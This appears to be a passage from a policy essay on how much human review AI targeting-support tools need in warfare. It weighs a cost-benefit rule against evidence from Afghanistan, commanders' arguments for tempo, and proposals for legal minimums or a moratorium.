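### What restraint cost in Afghanistan

Commanders often fear that waiting will get their own soldiers killed. The best evidence on this comes from Afghanistan, where the American-led force tightened its rules on the use of force in 2009 and trained soldiers in "tactical patience", or waiting when the situation allowed it. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a lessons paper for the US Joint Staff, found that the force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties. Larry Lewis, the adviser on civilian harm who later criticised the lack of assessment in the Iran campaign, wrote the paper.

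USIP's *Protecting Civilians Is a Crucial Policy for U.S. Military, Report Says* cites United Nations figures that support the same conclusion. American and NATO forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012. The new rules may not explain the whole drop, because the share would also have fallen if the Taliban had killed more civilians, and the number of foreign troops rose over the same period.

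Many veterans and some of their commanders disagreed. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013) reports that they openly criticised the rules and says the Taliban frequently used civilians as shields. Their complaint and Lewis's finding could both be right, because an average over a whole war can hide cases where a platoon lost men while waiting for permission to fire. Still, the figures suggest that delay usually did less harm than the critics believed. They are weak evidence about delay in striking missile launchers, which the Taliban did not have.

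Lewis's paper also reports an independent assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that planned American attacks were relatively good at avoiding civilian casualties, and that the main worry was hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities. If hurried proposals are wrong more often, *p* should be higher for the truck than for the building. Raising the truck's *p* from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the gain from the ten-minute review to 0.60 and reduces the loss from waiting to 0.45, so the commander should wait after all.

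### The chance of losing the programme

A mistake may also close the programme. If *q* is the chance of that and *L* is the value of the tool's future use, the gain from review becomes

*p* × *e* × (*H* + *q* × *L*)

Suppose *L* is 500, meaning the tool would add as much value over its lifetime as 500 correct strikes. If one mistake in a thousand closes the programme, *H* effectively rises from 10 to 10.5, which does not change the decision about the truck. If one in 50 does, *H* rises to 20, the gain doubles to 0.60, and the review becomes worthwhile.

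Past scandals suggest that *q* is low for targeting tools used abroad and higher for tools that search citizens' records. The term also assumes that the programme is worth keeping. If the tool does more harm than good, *L* is negative and closing the programme is a benefit.

### Objections to the rule

A human life and a destroyed launcher have no common unit, so any value for *H* looks arbitrary. Felter and Shapiro reply that the law of war already practically forces commanders to make such a calculation, because the principle of proportionality requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers this weighing a qualitative judgement and warns against replacing it with statistics.

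The rule can avoid part of the problem by giving a break-even point instead of an answer. A commander then has to judge only whether one wrongful strike is worse than losing 16 real targets, without putting a value on a life. For most buildings, the comparison is between 30 wrongful strikes and one lost target, and few people would need to measure both in a common unit to decide which is worse.

It is harder to decide whose lives count, and how much. Felter and Shapiro recall an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. Soldiers clearing a French town could shout a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar. The warning might save a family, but it would let any Germans hiding there attack first. Walzer argues that the soldiers must accept the extra risk. Someone who agrees with him will give a civilian's death more weight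 than a soldier's, and the rule cannot be used to determine whether that is right.

Nobody knows *p* for a new tool either. This matters for the truck, because the decision to review depends on whether *p* is above or below about 8%, and a little-tested tool could easily be on either side. For the building, review is worthwhile as long as more than about one proposal in 6,000 is wrong. By the rule of three, a team would need about 18,000 error-free test cases to show that a tool's error rate is lower than that. A force that has not done such testing should therefore review proposals about buildings, however good the tool seems.

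Forces can estimate *e* by planting errors. They can estimate *p* by following up strikes, but this takes persistence. According to JCOA, reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

Legal duties apply however high *V* is. If a check is feasible, the attacker must make it even when the formula gives a negative result. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the presumption of protection applies however valuable the target would be. The rule is only for choosing among lawful options, such as whether to add a third reviewer.

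A commander in a hurry could also misuse the rule by choosing a low *s*. If the plan sets a midnight deadline for hitting a warehouse, an officer may treat the opportunity as lost at one minute past, even though the warehouse will still be there. Human Rights Watch argues that, legally, an army that compresses its own timetable cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping feasible precautions. The value of *s* should depend on what the enemy or the target may do, and someone outside the strike team should be able to check it.

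Given these limits, the rule is most useful well before a strike. Commanders won't have time to multiply five numbers while a missile approaches, but planners can work through typical cases in peacetime and set a review time for each kind of target. Under the rule, a commander who wants to skip a check also has to argue that the tool is rarely wrong, that the check would not help, or that the target is about to leave, and evidence can support or refute each of these claims.

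### Gaining review without delay

Some methods improve *e* or reduce *p* without lowering *s*.

Checking targets in advance moves the work to a time when nobody is waiting for the result. It works best for buildings, but it can also help with truck-mounted launchers, since staff can map the schools and clinics along a road before a launcher drives down it. They still cannot know beforehand which truck will be the launcher. Early checks also become outdated, and headquarters staff with a list marked "checked" may be less inclined to look again.

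An expiry date on each record would limit the use of outdated intelligence. American commands already set a maximum age for the intelligence behind a target, and software could enforce it by blocking any strike based on an expired record. If 10,000 records each take 15 minutes to recheck, a one-year limit requires about seven hours of work a day, while a 30-day limit requires 83 hours, or seven analysts on 12-hour shifts. Overworked analysts may renew records without looking at them. Expiry dates also don't catch changes between checks, so a clinic that opens the day after a check would be missing from the record until the next one.

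Reviewers can also work in parallel, but this takes more staff at once and adds little if they all read the same record.

A force can also match the length of review to how easily it can undo an action. Sending a drone to follow a truck needs almost no review, because the drone can turn back, while an attack needs the most. Following the truck also gains time, because a truck under observation is harder to lose. Soldiers at checkpoints can similarly use pen flares or laser dazzlers to warn a driver to stop before anyone shoots. JCOA found that such tools had averted the need for deadly force, but that units did not always have or use them. Reversible steps can still do damage. A diverted drone leaves another unit without cover, and a warning that gives a frightened family time to respond gives an attacker the same time.

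Finally, a headquarters can rule that a strike does not go ahead by default if time runs out before the review is complete. Reviewers then do not have to approve a target just because they are out of time. This default would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, so defensive systems need an exception, and commanders may be tempted to call other strikes defensive to use it. An enemy who learns the time limit can also keep moving before it expires.

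The equipment has to follow the default too. After the first Patriot friendly-fire shootdown of 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. According to ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, an officer then ordered launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that this order would make the system fire automatically, and the automatic firing caused the second shootdown.

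### Commanders who stress tempo

Senior American commanders argue that an army that decides faster than its enemy can strike first and lose fewer people. Admiral Cooper said in a March 2026 video that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop). Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can process data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, thinks the critical question is whether AI supports the chain of steps leading to an attack or controls it (Task & Purpose).

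These commanders have in mind cases where the rule's *V* is high and its *s* is low. They are right about incoming missiles and often about launchers preparing to fire. Their argument is weaker when they apply it to a whole campaign, because most of the targets will still be there tomorrow. Deptula's distinction is also less clear in practice, because software that proposes targets faster than people can check them may in effect control the result.

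Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 concerns a longer race, to adopt military AI before other countries do. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to report monthly on how quickly projects deploy AI and complete their operational cycles. The Department of War will also measure how much people use the systems and how they affect missions, but the strategy does not require error rates. A country that adopts AI much later than its rivals could lose a war. That is a serious reason to speed up adoption by testing quickly and hiring more testers, but it has little bearing on whether an officer should spend 15 minutes checking a building.

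### Researchers who look beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think armed forces are neglecting uses of AI outside targeting, such as planning ammunition deliveries and scheduling aircraft, though they do not oppose its use in targeting. Delivery companies solve similar problems every day. The rule helps explain the appeal of these other uses. If software sends a truckload of shells to the wrong battery, the army can usually send another, so *H* is low and a light review is enough, unless the battery runs out of shells during a fight.

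They also point out that a force can spend the time it saves on more review. Assigning aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours, and with software it might take only a few. If that frees ten hours, 25 analysts could do the 250 hours of image comparison that 1,000 targets need, without delaying any flights.

A headquarters might not use the time this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders may cut people and time from decisions once they see how fast the software is, and that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has done it. They conclude that the effect on civilians will largely depend on how well leaders implement and oversee the tools, which is plausible but won't reassure anyone who distrusts those leaders.

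### Legal minimums for review

Other groups would keep the tools but limit how quickly they are used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and they want people to review every such target carefully at every stage. If that review were applied uniformly, forces would miss many real moving targets, and by the rule above it suits planned targets better.

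ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI bases the figure on research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after seven. Part of that research concerns drivers taking over from automated cars, who only have to understand the road in front of them. Five seconds may be enough to notice that a weapon is pointing at a friendly aircraft, but it is too short to find out who uses a building, so a minimum for decision-support tools would have to be much longer.

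Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, propose such a minimum waiting period for AI recommendations generally, without giving a length. They argue that in the known targeting errors in Gaza and Iran, urgency was not what prevented a proper review. The Minab school case fits that argument. However, a reviewer could let the waiting period run out and then approve the recommendation without having examined it. Küsters and Conradie also concede that limits on one side alone would put it at a disadvantage, so they want international commitments that each side can verify.

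### Groups that want a halt

The groups calling for a halt differ on what it should cover. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would cover AI as the basis for targeting decisions. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by Guyot and Moyes (2026) for the British organisation Article 36, calls for a halt to AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. A joint statement published by Amnesty International (2026) goes further and asks companies and governments to stop providing AI for any part of the process that leads to an attack, explicitly including decision-support systems. According to Access Now, more than 200 organisations and individuals joined the call. Read literally, the statement could also rule out a tool that only warns that a target may be a school.

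Their strongest argument is that armies do not have the numbers they are relying on. Human Rights Watch says that tests and simulations can only partly show how an AI system will behave, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. If nobody knows *p*, and hurried reviewers catch so little that *e* is close to zero, calculating the right amount of review is pointless, and the safe course is to stop using the tool to choose targets. Guyot and Moyes also believe that human dignity requires that AI not be the primary basis for decisions about life and death, an objection that better testing could not answer.

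A halt also has drawbacks. Software could have helped catch the human error behind the Minab strike, and a halt would deprive an army under attack of help in finding the launchers firing at its cities. Supporters of the narrower moratorium can reply that armies could stop using software to nominate targets but keep warning tools.
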